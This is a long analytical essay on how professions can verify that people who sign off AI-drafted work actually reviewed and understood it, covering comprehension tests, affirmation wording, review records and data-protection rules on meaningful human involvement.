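Full comprehension audits would take about 52 hours each, far too long for most drains or clinic notes. But testers within an engineering firm would already know its standards and methods, so they would need much less preparation. If a senior colleague prepared for 45 minutes and then questioned the signer for 20, auditing 22 jobs a year would take about 31 hours of their combined time.

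Each profession has an occasion when someone could ask the questions. The quality reviewer of a public-company audit already talks to the engagement partner before the firm releases its report. In some outpatient clinics, a senior doctor already discusses each patient with the resident. A company's audit committee could question the chief executive about one difficult estimate each quarter. An engineering firm could adapt the questions that Florida's board may put to an engineer and ask them before the engineer seals the work.

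The pause after a failure also transfers well. A firm can hold back a drawing or an audit report until the signer can explain it, but a hospital can't sensibly hold back a note that the next doctor needs tonight. It would have to test a sample of notes afterwards and use the results for training.

Two features of the proposed audit would be harder to transfer. It lets different members of a team answer different questions, while a seal or a partner's approval belongs to one person. Its promise that nobody suffers for a failure is also difficult to keep in a licensed profession, because an engineer who fails an internal test has arguably shown that he or she was not in responsible charge, and a licensing board might want to see the result. Firms would probably get more honest answers by testing engineers before they sign, when they have not yet claimed anything.

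### Smear slides, baggage and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tested people in comparable jobs for decades, with mixed evidence on whether the tests helped.

#### Cervical smears

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that overworked American laboratories were missing cervical cancers, and Congress tightened the law the next year. Federal rules now limit each worker to 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes per slide. Before a laboratory reports the cases its technicians call normal, a more senior person must recheck at least 10% of them, including some from high-risk patients. Everyone who reads the slides also takes a test each year, usually of ten slides, with a pass mark of 90%. Anyone who calls a cancer normal fails, even if the other nine answers are right.

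The daily limit has some direct support. In a small 2010 study by Elsheikh and colleagues, technicians used a system that picks out the parts of each slide most worth examining. Their accuracy fell significantly when they reviewed more than 100 slides a day. The result is relevant to AI review because the software had made the faster pace possible.

Rechecking a random sample often fails to catch rare errors. If 1,000 slides reported as normal include five missed abnormalities, a random 100 has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Researchers have found that a quick second look at every slide reported as normal catches more misses than a full recheck of one in ten.

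The evidence for the annual test is even thinner. About one person in ten failed at the first attempt when national testing began in 2005, and failure rates later fell. People may have improved, but they also got used to the test, and the organisers got better at choosing slides. Over the same period, laboratories adopted tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer and better slide preparation, so any fall in missed cancers would be hard to attribute to the annual test.

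#### Airport baggage

Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a passenger's real bag. Whether the screener reports the image or misses it, the machine then reveals that it was fake. This tests screeners with planted errors during ordinary work, and they don't know in advance which bag contains the test.

One reason to use false images is that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. False images might help in a similar way, although with only a few each shift, threats would still be rare.

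The tests have not guaranteed good screening. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had carried fake weapons and explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. This is weak evidence about the false images, because some of the items were on people's bodies and not in bags. It does show that people can score well on one part of a job and fail at the rest. A firm that plants only wrong totals in its AI drafts would learn how well its reviewers catch wrong totals, but not how well they catch other errors.

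#### Nuclear reactors

American nuclear reactor operators must score at least 80% on a written exam and pass an operating test that includes emergencies in a simulator. They take further operating tests every year. Of the three precedents, this one comes closest to testing understanding, because operators have to work out what is wrong from the instruments and then act on it.

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. An instrument reading led the operators to believe there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The presidential commission that investigated found the operators' training greatly deficient, even though candidates from the plant had scored above the national average on the licensing exams. The operators had passed exams that did not cover the situation they later faced.

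Regulators then demanded better training and realistic simulators, and emergency shutdowns at American plants became much rarer over the next two decades. Equipment, procedures and management improved too, so nobody can say how much the exams contributed. Bodkin and colleagues also note that reactors follow well-understood principles, unlike AI models. This difference matters less when someone signs off on a drain or a set of accounts, because the signer has to understand the drain or the accounts rather than the AI model.

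### Quizzes for programmers

Some programmers have automated a small version of the test. *PR Quiz*, a tool by the developer dkamm, generates multiple-choice questions about a code change when a reviewer approves it, and can block the change until the reviewer passes. By default it ignores changes of fewer than 100 lines and allows ten minutes and three attempts. A similar tool, described in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, uses the AI model Claude to write the questions.

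These quizzes take very few resources and interrupt a reviewer at the right moment. But questions that a model generates from the change will probably cover what the change contains, not what it leaves out. A reviewer could also paste the questions into a chatbot. There seems to be no published evidence that either tool helps programmers catch more errors.

Short quizzes also make many mistakes by chance. If a person knows a share p of the material and the questions are a random selection from it, the chance of getting at least m of n questions right is

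Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. With a pass mark of 80%, this gives:

| Questions | Pass mark | Knows 60% of the material and passes | Knows 90% and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 4% |

On a ten-question quiz, a person who knows 60% of the material passes one time in six. If each question has four options and the person guesses whenever they don't know, they will get about 70% right and pass 38% of the time. With three attempts, their chance of passing at least once rises to 76%, even if every attempt uses new questions.

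The smear test has the same problem. If it gave no partial marks, a person who reads 90% of slides correctly would fail a ten-slide test about 26% of the time, and one who reads 80% correctly would pass about 38% of the time. The rules allow a retest, which most of the good readers who failed would pass, but it also gives the weaker ones another chance.

A firm can reduce these errors by combining the results of several quizzes over a year before judging anyone. It should also treat some questions as essential, so that a signer who gets nine out of ten but misses the question about the pond still fails. In the same way, anyone who calls a cancer normal fails the whole smear test.

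### Rehearsal and fluency

People can prepare for all these tests. An AI system can generate the likely questions and good answers, and a signer can learn them in an evening. Unpredictable follow-up questions help, as in the fictional audit. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* recommends that examiners also remove all the comments from AI-written code first, because otherwise a student can appear to understand it by reading the comments aloud. Similarly, an examiner could show the finance chief the table from the bad-debt memo without the paragraphs that explain it.

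Preparing for the test is a much smaller problem when the test comes before the signature. If the finance chief spends an evening learning why the oldest debts dominate the estimate, and can then answer new questions about it, the test has worked. Preparation is a bigger problem after the signature, when the tester wants to know what the signer understood at the time of signing.

Fluent speakers may also appear to understand more than they do. An engineer with a strong accent or a fear of oral exams might understand the drain perfectly but explain it badly, while a confident colleague might talk well enough to hide what they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and language, and to repeat each answer back to check they understood it. A tester can rely more on tasks that need few words, such as marking the error on a drawing.

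The largest trial of oral testing listed here shows how hard it is to know what such a test measures. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system examined 247 students in 546 sittings on code they had submitted. Their oral scores had no detectable relationship with the quality of their code, but students with better university grades tended to score higher (correlation 0.42). This fits the idea that good code no longer shows that its author understands it. But strong students may also just be better at exams, even on code they barely know.

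The trial suggests that cost need not rule out oral tests, since human examiners could hardly have questioned so many students individually. A firm that used an AI examiner would still need people to check a sample of the AI's grades.

### When the knowledge is spread across a team

No single person understands everything in a large company's accounts, so every chief executive would fail a test that required it. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists may not be so different from laypeople, whose understanding is coarse and full of gaps. Science still succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. Keil shares Hardwig's point about reliance and adds that knowing whom to ask is a skill.

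A tester can allow for this by letting the signer answer some questions by naming the person who checked. "The treasurer checked the loan terms, and I asked her about the two that expire in March" is a good answer if the treasurer confirms it, but "The team looked at that" is not. Bodkin and colleagues require at least one contributor to be able to answer questions on each important aspect. They also suggest that when an expert leaves, colleagues who keep building on an important system should have about two months to regain the lost understanding.

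Sometimes everyone on a team assumes that someone else understands how the work fits together, but no one does. Willison (2026) quotes the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey on a group of students she coached. By the seventh or eighth week, they could no longer make simple changes to their program without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Asking each student only about their own part might not have revealed this. The signer should therefore be able to explain how the parts fit together, even when other people can explain each part better.

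### Whether understanding predicts catching errors

These tests would be less useful if people who understood a piece of work were no better at finding its mistakes. Limited evidence suggests that they are better.

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closest to testing it. Each of 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with an AI model's help, and read only the description of a third. They then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in all three. On average they found:

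| Code | Errors found | Average time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

People did best on code they had written and worst on code they had never seen, as one would expect if understanding helps. But the researchers measured understanding by how well people found errors, so the experiment can't show that understanding predicts error-finding.

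Memory also explains some of the result. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Those errors were changes to programs that had once worked. The errors a signer needs to catch are usually in the draft from the start, so remembering the draft doesn't help find them.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who knew how to solve a problem could judge an AI's answer without any explanation. Those with only some familiarity were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the AI's reasoning. They did best when they saw arguments for and against the answer. Partial understanding may therefore be risky for a signer, who can follow a persuasive explanation without knowing enough to reject it.

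Even a signer who fully understands the work can miss an error, as the missed diabetic emergency showed. A signer could answer every question about the bad-debt memo correctly on Monday and approve a faulty one on Friday afternoon. Firms should therefore test understanding and error-finding separately, then compare the results, which could help show whether the two are linked. If reviewers who explain one draft well go on to find more planted errors in the next, the oral questions are worth the time. Otherwise, the firm would do better to use that time for tests with planted errors.

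## Wording the affirmation, and whether signing makes people careful

Testing signers takes time, so most organisations rely instead on an affirmation duty, which requires the signer to state that a review took place. Rule-makers hope the statement will make people careful as well as honest. The evidence for this is mixed, and the effect seems to depend largely on what the signer has to state.

### Chief executives after 2002

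In June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem later found that share prices barely reacted to the certifications. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked only at the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose. Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so investors may have learned more from bank officers' certifications.

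Share prices show what investors thought of the certificates, not whether officers read their reports more carefully. Cohen, Dey and Lys came closer to measuring conduct in a 2008 study. They found that companies had for years increasingly used accounting estimates to make profits look better, and did so less after 2002. But companies increasingly managed profits in other ways, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward.

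None of this isolates the effect of the signature. The same act created the PCAOB, raised penalties and tightened the rules on internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse. Any of these could have made them more careful.

### Audit partners who sign by name

The rules on audit partners allow a cleaner test, because countries introduced them at different times. Britain has required the engagement partner to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, and with similar companies in the United States and the rest of Europe. In the first year, there was a fall in abnormal accruals, the accounting adjustments to profit that a company's business does not explain. Researchers treat these as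 a sign of manipulation. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors issued more qualified reports and charged higher fees.

The Netherlands introduced a similar rule. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the rule, using Britain as the control, and found no substantial change.

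The American rule is weaker because the firm signs the report and names the partner only on a separate form, which it can file up to 35 days after the report. The rule took effect on 31 January 2017. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality and higher fees in the first year.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of anything else that changed that year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, therefore added control groups. One group was companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting. If naming makes partners more careful, audits with newly named partners should have improved more than audits at these companies. On eight of nine measures of quality, the difference was not statistically significant. Fees for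 audits with newly named partners rose about 4% more than fees at the companies that had already named theirs, but not significantly more than fees in a second control group.

The estimates were precise enough that the study would probably have detected an effect as large as the British one. Carcello and Li had found that the British rule reduced abnormal accruals by 0.041. For the American rule, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so any benefit was probably less than half as large.

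One explanation is that signing the report makes a difference but being named on a form doesn't. The Dutch result counts against that view, because Dutch partners did have to sign. Another is that inspections, lawsuits and firms' own quality controls already made partners feel accountable, as American audit firms argued when they opposed the rule. That argument served the firms' interests, but the results are consistent with it.

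Signing also can't make a person careful if someone else adds the signature for them. The Financial Reporting Council's *Amanda Nightingale Particulars of Fact and Acts of Misconduct* describes a senior manager at the audit firm BDO who, between 2015 and 2019, inserted electronic copies of partners' signatures into audit reports without their authorisation.

### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, having people sign a declaration before filling in a form, instead of afterwards, seemed a nearly free way to make them more honest. Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported this effect in 2012, based on two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Signing first was supposed to bring ethics to mind while people could still act on it. Customers who signed at the top reported driving 10.3% more miles,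 which would tend to raise their premiums. Governments around the world tried to apply the finding.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 participants. All five of the original authors took part. One study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. None of the six found that signing first reduced cheating.

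The paper also published the insurance data. According to the blog Data Colada, as many customers had reported driving 40,000 miles as 10,000, but nobody had reported more than 50,000. Real mileage isn't spread that evenly, but numbers from a random number generator are. Thousands of customers had also apparently written down their mileage without rounding it. The blog concluded that somebody had fabricated the data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

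Moving the signature line probably has no effect, but signing itself still might. Nearly everyone in the new studies signed somewhere, and Kristal and colleagues warn that they have too little evidence to compare signing with not signing.

A much larger experiment, reported by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, did make such a comparison. In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they earned money and paid tax on whatever income they reported. Some saw one of 21 honesty oaths and others saw none. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of income that people reported, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved tax evasion.

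That oath specified the exact behaviour required, which was to report income from the task correctly. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) adds that the next most effective oath stated that misreporting was forbidden, while appeals to morality did surprisingly little. Two of the oaths, including the most effective one, worked better when people had to retype them instead of ticking a box.

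This is the best evidence here that wording matters, but it concerns lying. The players knew their true income, whereas a doctor who overlooks a wrong dose in an AI draft is not lying. A specific oath may stop a signer from claiming a check that never happened, but this evidence doesn't show whether it makes the check any better.

### Expecting to answer for the work

Experiments on automation bias come closer to the signer's problem. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, half of them with a computer aid. Of the six events the aid failed to report, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while those without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about four times in six, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

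Telling people they will be held accountable may not make them more careful. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with professional pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

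Students have been easier to influence. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. In another experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, students made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. Having to answer for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not help in the same way. Holding doctors accountable for clearing their inbox by a deadline may therefore not make them more careful.

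In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision. They also shouldn't know what that person wants to hear.

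An ordinary sign-off meets few of these conditions. The signer often reaches the signature line after reading the draft and deciding it looks fine. People ask questions only if something goes wrong, perhaps years later, and then mostly about the outcome. A firm could do better with little effort by giving the signer the affirmation before the draft and having a knowledgeable colleague occasionally ask about it.

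### Lawyers who certify their use of AI

The courts have run the largest test of affirmation duties for AI work, though not by design. It began with *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which an airline passenger's lawyers cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz did the research, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document, declaring that its contents were true and correct. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the decisions. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

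Some judges responded by requiring certificates. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify at the start of a case either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, required lawyers to disclose any use of AI and to certify that they had already verified every citation, rather than promise a later check.

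Other courts thought this unnecessary. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court already certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed an AI certificate in 2023 and dropped the idea the next year.

Invented citations kept appearing in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-fabricated material. It grew from about 120 entries in May 2025 to more than 500 by that November. Some lawyers broke explicit rules. In 2024 a court in eastern Texas fined a lawyer $2,000 over a brief that cited two non-existent cases, although a local rule required lawyers to verify AI-generated content.

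The count can't show that certification failed. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-drafted briefs one year and 5% contain an invented case. Two years later they file 20,000, and certificates have helped cut the share to 1%. The number of bad briefs has still risen from 50 to 200. Opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so courts now discover more of them. Many entries on the list involve people without a lawyer, and most courts never required a certificate.

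Federal courts generally assign cases at random among the judges in a district, and some judges require certificates while others don't. Researchers could therefore take a few thousand filings from each group, look up every citation and compare the error rates. Lawyers who appear before both kinds of judge might carry the habit of checking from one to the other, which would make certificates look less effective than they are, but the comparison would still be far more informative than the total.

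### What surveyors have to write down

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value property and inspect buildings around the world, goes further than asking for a certificate. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), applies to AI output that materially affects a surveyor's service, such as a document summary that the surveyor relies on in a report. The standard took effect on 9 March 2026, according to RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*.

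For each such output, the surveyor must make a written decision about its reliability. The decision has to cover:

- any relevant assumptions;
- the main concerns about reliability, including the underlying data, and the reason for each;
- whether anything could reduce each concern;
- how the concerns affect the output's overall reliability, and whether it can reasonably serve its purpose.

Suppose an AI system summarises 60 leases so that a surveyor can value an office block. The surveyor might assume that the client supplied every lease. Some leases are poor scans, so the surveyor might also worry that the summary missed clauses that let tenants leave early. Reading the ten largest leases in full would reduce that concern. The surveyor could then conclude that the summary is good enough for a valuation, but not for deciding whether to evict someone.

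Writing this almost forces a surveyor to think about where the summary might be wrong. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare the decision or supervise whoever does, and must accept responsibility for using the output. If the output is not fit for use, the surveyor must tell the client in writing.

However, the standard's list doesn't explicitly require surveyors to state what they checked. It covers their concerns and what could be done about them, so a surveyor could note that reading the ten largest leases would help and then not read them. Clients also see a favourable decision only if they ask for it.

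When a firm automates a task or produces a high volume of outputs, it generally doesn't need to write a decision for each output and must instead check random samples at regular intervals. This is sensible, but the standard doesn't specify how many outputs to check or how often, and a firm would learn very little from checking three a year.

### Five wordings compared

A useful way to compare affirmations is by what would prove them false. If almost nothing could, the signer has little reason to do more work before signing.

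| Wording | What would show that it was false | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
| "I have reviewed this report." | Proof that the signer never looked at it | Almost nothing |
| "It is correct to the best of my knowledge." | Proof that the signer knew of an error | That the signer claims to know of no error |
| "I have looked up every citation in a legal database." | Usually, one citation to a case that doesn't exist | Which kind of error should be absent |
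| A RICS reliability decision | Proof that the surveyor left out a known concern | What worries the surveyor |
| A list of what the signer checked, how, what they did not check and what they took on trust | Proof that one of the listed checks didn't happen | Where errors could remain |

LoDuca had read the document, so he could sincerely have said that he had reviewed it. To say that he had looked up the six decisions, he would have had to either lie or discover that they didn't exist.

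The citation certificate is the easiest to enforce, but it covers only one kind of error. A lawyer could confirm that every cited case exists without noticing that one supports the other side. A narrow certificate is probably best for an error that a profession already knows about, but the list in the last row is more useful for a long report that could be wrong in many ways.

### A specimen affirmation

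Suppose an AI system has written a 46-page drainage report for the 40-acre housing site with the pond. The engineer who signs it might write:

> I approve this report for sizing the main storm drain. It does not assess flooding from the river. An AI system drafted the whole report after I chose the design storm and gave it the land survey. I measured the drainage area on the survey, looked up the rainfall intensity and runoff coefficient, and walked the site on 3 November. The draft used the Rational Method, which does not allow for storage in the pond, so I recalculated the peak flow with a method that does. I got 52 cubic feet per second, against 64 in the draft, and kept 64 because it is the safer figure. I also compared 60 of the other 210 figures, chosen at random, with their sources and found no errors. I did not check the remaining 150 figures or the cost estimates in section 6. I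 relied on the land survey, the published rainfall data and the laboratory's soil tests without checking them. The flow depends heavily on how much of the site is paved, so if shops replace houses on more than four acres, an engineer must size the drain again.

An engineer who did this work could write it in about 15 minutes, but one who had only read the draft would have to invent a site visit, a calculation and a sample of 60 figures.

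The client can also use the affirmation. Someone planning the budget can see from it that they shouldn't rely on section 6. Finding no errors in a random sample of 60 of the 210 figures makes it unlikely that more than eight of them all are wrong, provided the engineer recognises every error in the sample. A future developer can learn from the last paragraph when the approval stops being valid, which a seal alone would not show.

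A tester could draw good questions from the specimen, such as why the pond lowers the peak flow. But the specimen doesn't prove that the engineer understood the drain, since a well-briefed colleague could have written it. It also can't replace wording fixed by law, as in the chief executive's certificate, although an officer could keep a similar statement to support the certificate.

### Whether detailed wording becomes boilerplate too

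The obvious objection is that people will copy this too. After 50 drainage reports, the engineer will have a template with "I walked the site on" already typed in. An AI system could fill in the rest, including how many figures the engineer supposedly checked.

Changes to British audit reports suggest that a requirement for specific facts can produce them. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) note that people have long called the standard audit report uninformative boilerplate, because its wording is largely fixed and the auditor either qualifies the opinion or doesn't. In 2013 Britain began requiring auditors to describe the main risks of misstatement as well. These descriptions are more detailed and vary more from company to company, though that doesn't prove that the auditors worked any harder.

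Copying is also easier to spot in a detailed statement than in "I have reviewed this," which would look normal in every report. Fifty reports that all describe a clean sample of 60 figures and a site visit on a Tuesday would look suspicious. A firm can make copying harder by leaving the form blank, having signers write down each check as they do it, and asking for something that could be true only of this job, such as an error they corrected or the assumption that worried them most. It should also reserve the detailed form for work where an error would matter, because requiring six paragraphs about a monthly summary of taxi fares would teach people to paste.

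Legal risk may discourage signers from stating what they did not check more than laziness does. "I did not check the cost estimates" is honest and helpful, but it could look bad in court, and a client comparing two engineers may prefer the one who simply writes "reviewed". A careful signer who volunteers the details is therefore at a disadvantage unless the client or the regulator requires the same details from everyone. Signers might also protect themselves by listing nearly everything as unchecked, but the client can then at least see how little the signature covers and refuse to accept it.

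No experiment seems to have tested whether the longer form makes professionals catch more errors. A large firm could run one fairly easily by giving half its reviewers the short wording and half the long one, planting the same errors in their drafts, and comparing how many each group caught. If the two groups did equally well, clients would still learn more from the long form, but the firm would need another way to make its reviewers careful.

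## Recording the review and judging it afterwards

If the new drain floods a street in 2031, somebody, perhaps a licensing board, an insurer or a court, will have to decide whether the engineer who sealed the design really reviewed it. The engineer may no longer remember the job, so the decision will depend mostly on the records the firm kept.

### Evidence of a real review

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show | How someone could fake it |
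|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | There was too little time for the review the signer claims | Whether the signer was paying attention | Leave the document open over lunch |
| Pages opened | The signer never saw a page | Whether the signer read the others | Scroll to the end, or have a script do it |
| Changes and questions | The signer thought about a particular passage | Whether the signer looked at the rest | Reword a few sentences, or have an AI write the questions |
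| Rejections | The signer sometimes refused | Whether the signer refused the right drafts | Reject a few over formatting |
| Calculations kept | How the signer tested a result | Whether the method suited the job | Have an AI produce them afterwards |
| Authority to refuse | The rules allowed a refusal | Whether anyone dared to refuse | Write a policy that nobody uses |

The most useful records are specific to the job. If the engineer wrote to a colleague two days before sealing the design to ask why the draft ignored the pond, somebody had probably thought about the site. A count of edits is much weaker evidence, because doctors in the patient-message experiment edited faulty drafts and left the errors in. Timestamps are stronger evidence when they come from a system the signer can't alter. At BF Borgers, approvals seconds apart pointed to the fraud even though every signature was in place.

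Missing records are harder to interpret, because an engineer who prints the report and checks it with a pencil leaves no trace in the software. In North Carolina the missing record would count against the engineer, who has to prove responsible charge.

An investigator also knows that an error got through, which makes any review look careless. Suppose half of a firm's signers review properly and catch 60% of errors, while the other half approve everything unread. When an error gets through, the chance that the signer had not read the draft rises from 50% to 71%. That would justify opening the file, but it isn't enough to take away a licence.

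### A reading-time check

Suppose a report has 120 pages of 400 words each, or 48,000 words in total. At 240 words a minute, roughly the average for adults reading English non-fiction, it takes 200 minutes to read. If t is the time between opening and approval, r the reading speed and W the number of words, the signer could have read at most this share of it:

t × r / W

A signer who approved the report after 12 minutes had time to read 2,880 words at 240 words a minute, or 6% of the text. Someone who reads twice as fast could have covered 12%. Reading all of it in 12 minutes would have required a speed of 4,000 words a minute.

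There can be innocent explanations, such as the signer having read an earlier draft and needing to see only the changes, or having worked from a printed copy. The judgment also depends on what the signer claimed. Twelve minutes is too short to justify signing "I have read this report", but it is long enough to look up four figures. A signer who claimed only to have done that, as in the specimen affirmation, may have told the truth.

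A long review time proves much less than a short one, because the log measures only how long the document was open, and a person can read every word without being able to explain any of it. If a firm sets a minimum of 200 minutes, many of its logs will probably show times just above that.

### A long run of approvals

Rejections are more informative over many jobs than on a single one. With p as the share of faulty drafts and d as the detection rate, as in the sampling formula, the chance of approving n drafts in a row, without rejecting any sound ones by mistake, is

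(1 − pd)ⁿ

Suppose a reviewer has approved 300 drafts without a single rejection. If 5% of the drafts were faulty, someone who catches a third of errors would have had only a 0.6% chance of approving them all, so this reviewer almost certainly did worse than that. If only 1% were faulty, the chance is 37%, and the run is weak evidence about the reviewer. The investigator therefore needs a separate estimate of the tool's error rate, from planted errors or from mistakes found later.

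### How data-protection law judges the human reviewer

For years, European data-protection authorities have had to judge whether a person really made a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The restriction has exceptions, such as explicit consent. It also does not apply when a person makes the decision, so organisations have a reason to add a person who does very little.

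Under the European regulators' joint guidelines, organisations can't escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance also requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

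Courts have in some cases treated decisions as automated even when a person was formally involved. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides on the loan. Earlier that year, Amsterdam's appeal court considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a more recent €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

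Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, as Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, reports. The new law states that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the phrase in draft guidance from March, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

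- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Someone has to review every decision before the organisation applies it to the person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

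The ICO made two further points in 2019 that would help an investigator (Data Protection Report, 2019). Reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agree with it and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. The second point puts the burden of proof on the organisation, and a client who relies on a professional's signature would probably want that too.

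In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming. An impact assessment from ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The consequences of failing the test differ between the EU and Britain. In the EU, a nominal review can make the decision unlawful. Britain now allows most solely automated decisions, so an organisation there mainly has to give people safeguards, such as a way to contest the result.

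These rules cover decisions about people, not drainage designs or company accounts, but most of the criteria would transfer to professional sign-off with little change. An investigator could ask whether the signer had the authority to refuse, was competent in the subject, and looked at the underlying evidence before the work was released.

The rule against spot checks carries over to whole jobs, because a seal on one drain implies that somebody looked at that drain. The rule would be unreasonable within a single 900-page report, where sampling may be the best available check. The training criterion is more about the tool than the content. A reviewer could meet all five criteria and still explain the decision badly, so meeting them is better evidence of control than of understanding.

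### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a complex system's failure, protecting the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

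Sometimes the person overseeing a system deserves part of the blame. In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although federal investigators also criticised its supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. The driver could have watched the road, but Uber had given her the job of watching for rare failures in a system that usually works, which people do badly.

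A signer can be in much the same position. The engineer with more AI drafts than hours to review them works for a firm that chose to generate the drafts and collects the fees for them. If the engineer spends 45 minutes on each draft instead of two hours and misses a pond, the licensing board will find only the engineer's name on the drawing. After the Hyatt Regency case, an engineer in Missouri could hardly argue that the duty that comes with the seal belonged to someone else.

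### Whether the signer could have refused

Unlike the pilots, the engineer knew about the problem beforehand and could have declined to sign. Professional licences exist partly for this reason. The public gives engineers and doctors the exclusive right to approve certain work, and expects them to withhold approval when they haven't been able to check it.

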